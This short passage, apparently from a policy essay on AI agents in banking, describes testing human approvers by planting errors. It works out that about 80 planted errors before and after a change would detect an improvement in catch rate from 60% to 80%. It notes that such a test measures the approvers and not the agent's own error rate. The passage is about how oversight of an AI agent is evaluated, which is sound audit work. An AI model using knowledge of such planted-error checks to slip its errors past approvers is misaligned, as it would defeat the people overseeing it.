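Testing the safeguards directly takes much less data. Suppose approvers catch 60% of planted errors, and a regulator wants to know whether new approval triggers and better screens raise that to 80%. Planting about 80 errors before the change and 80 after would give the same 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A bank could plant that many in a few months. The result would show whether approvers had become better at catching errors, but not whether the agent was making fewer of them.
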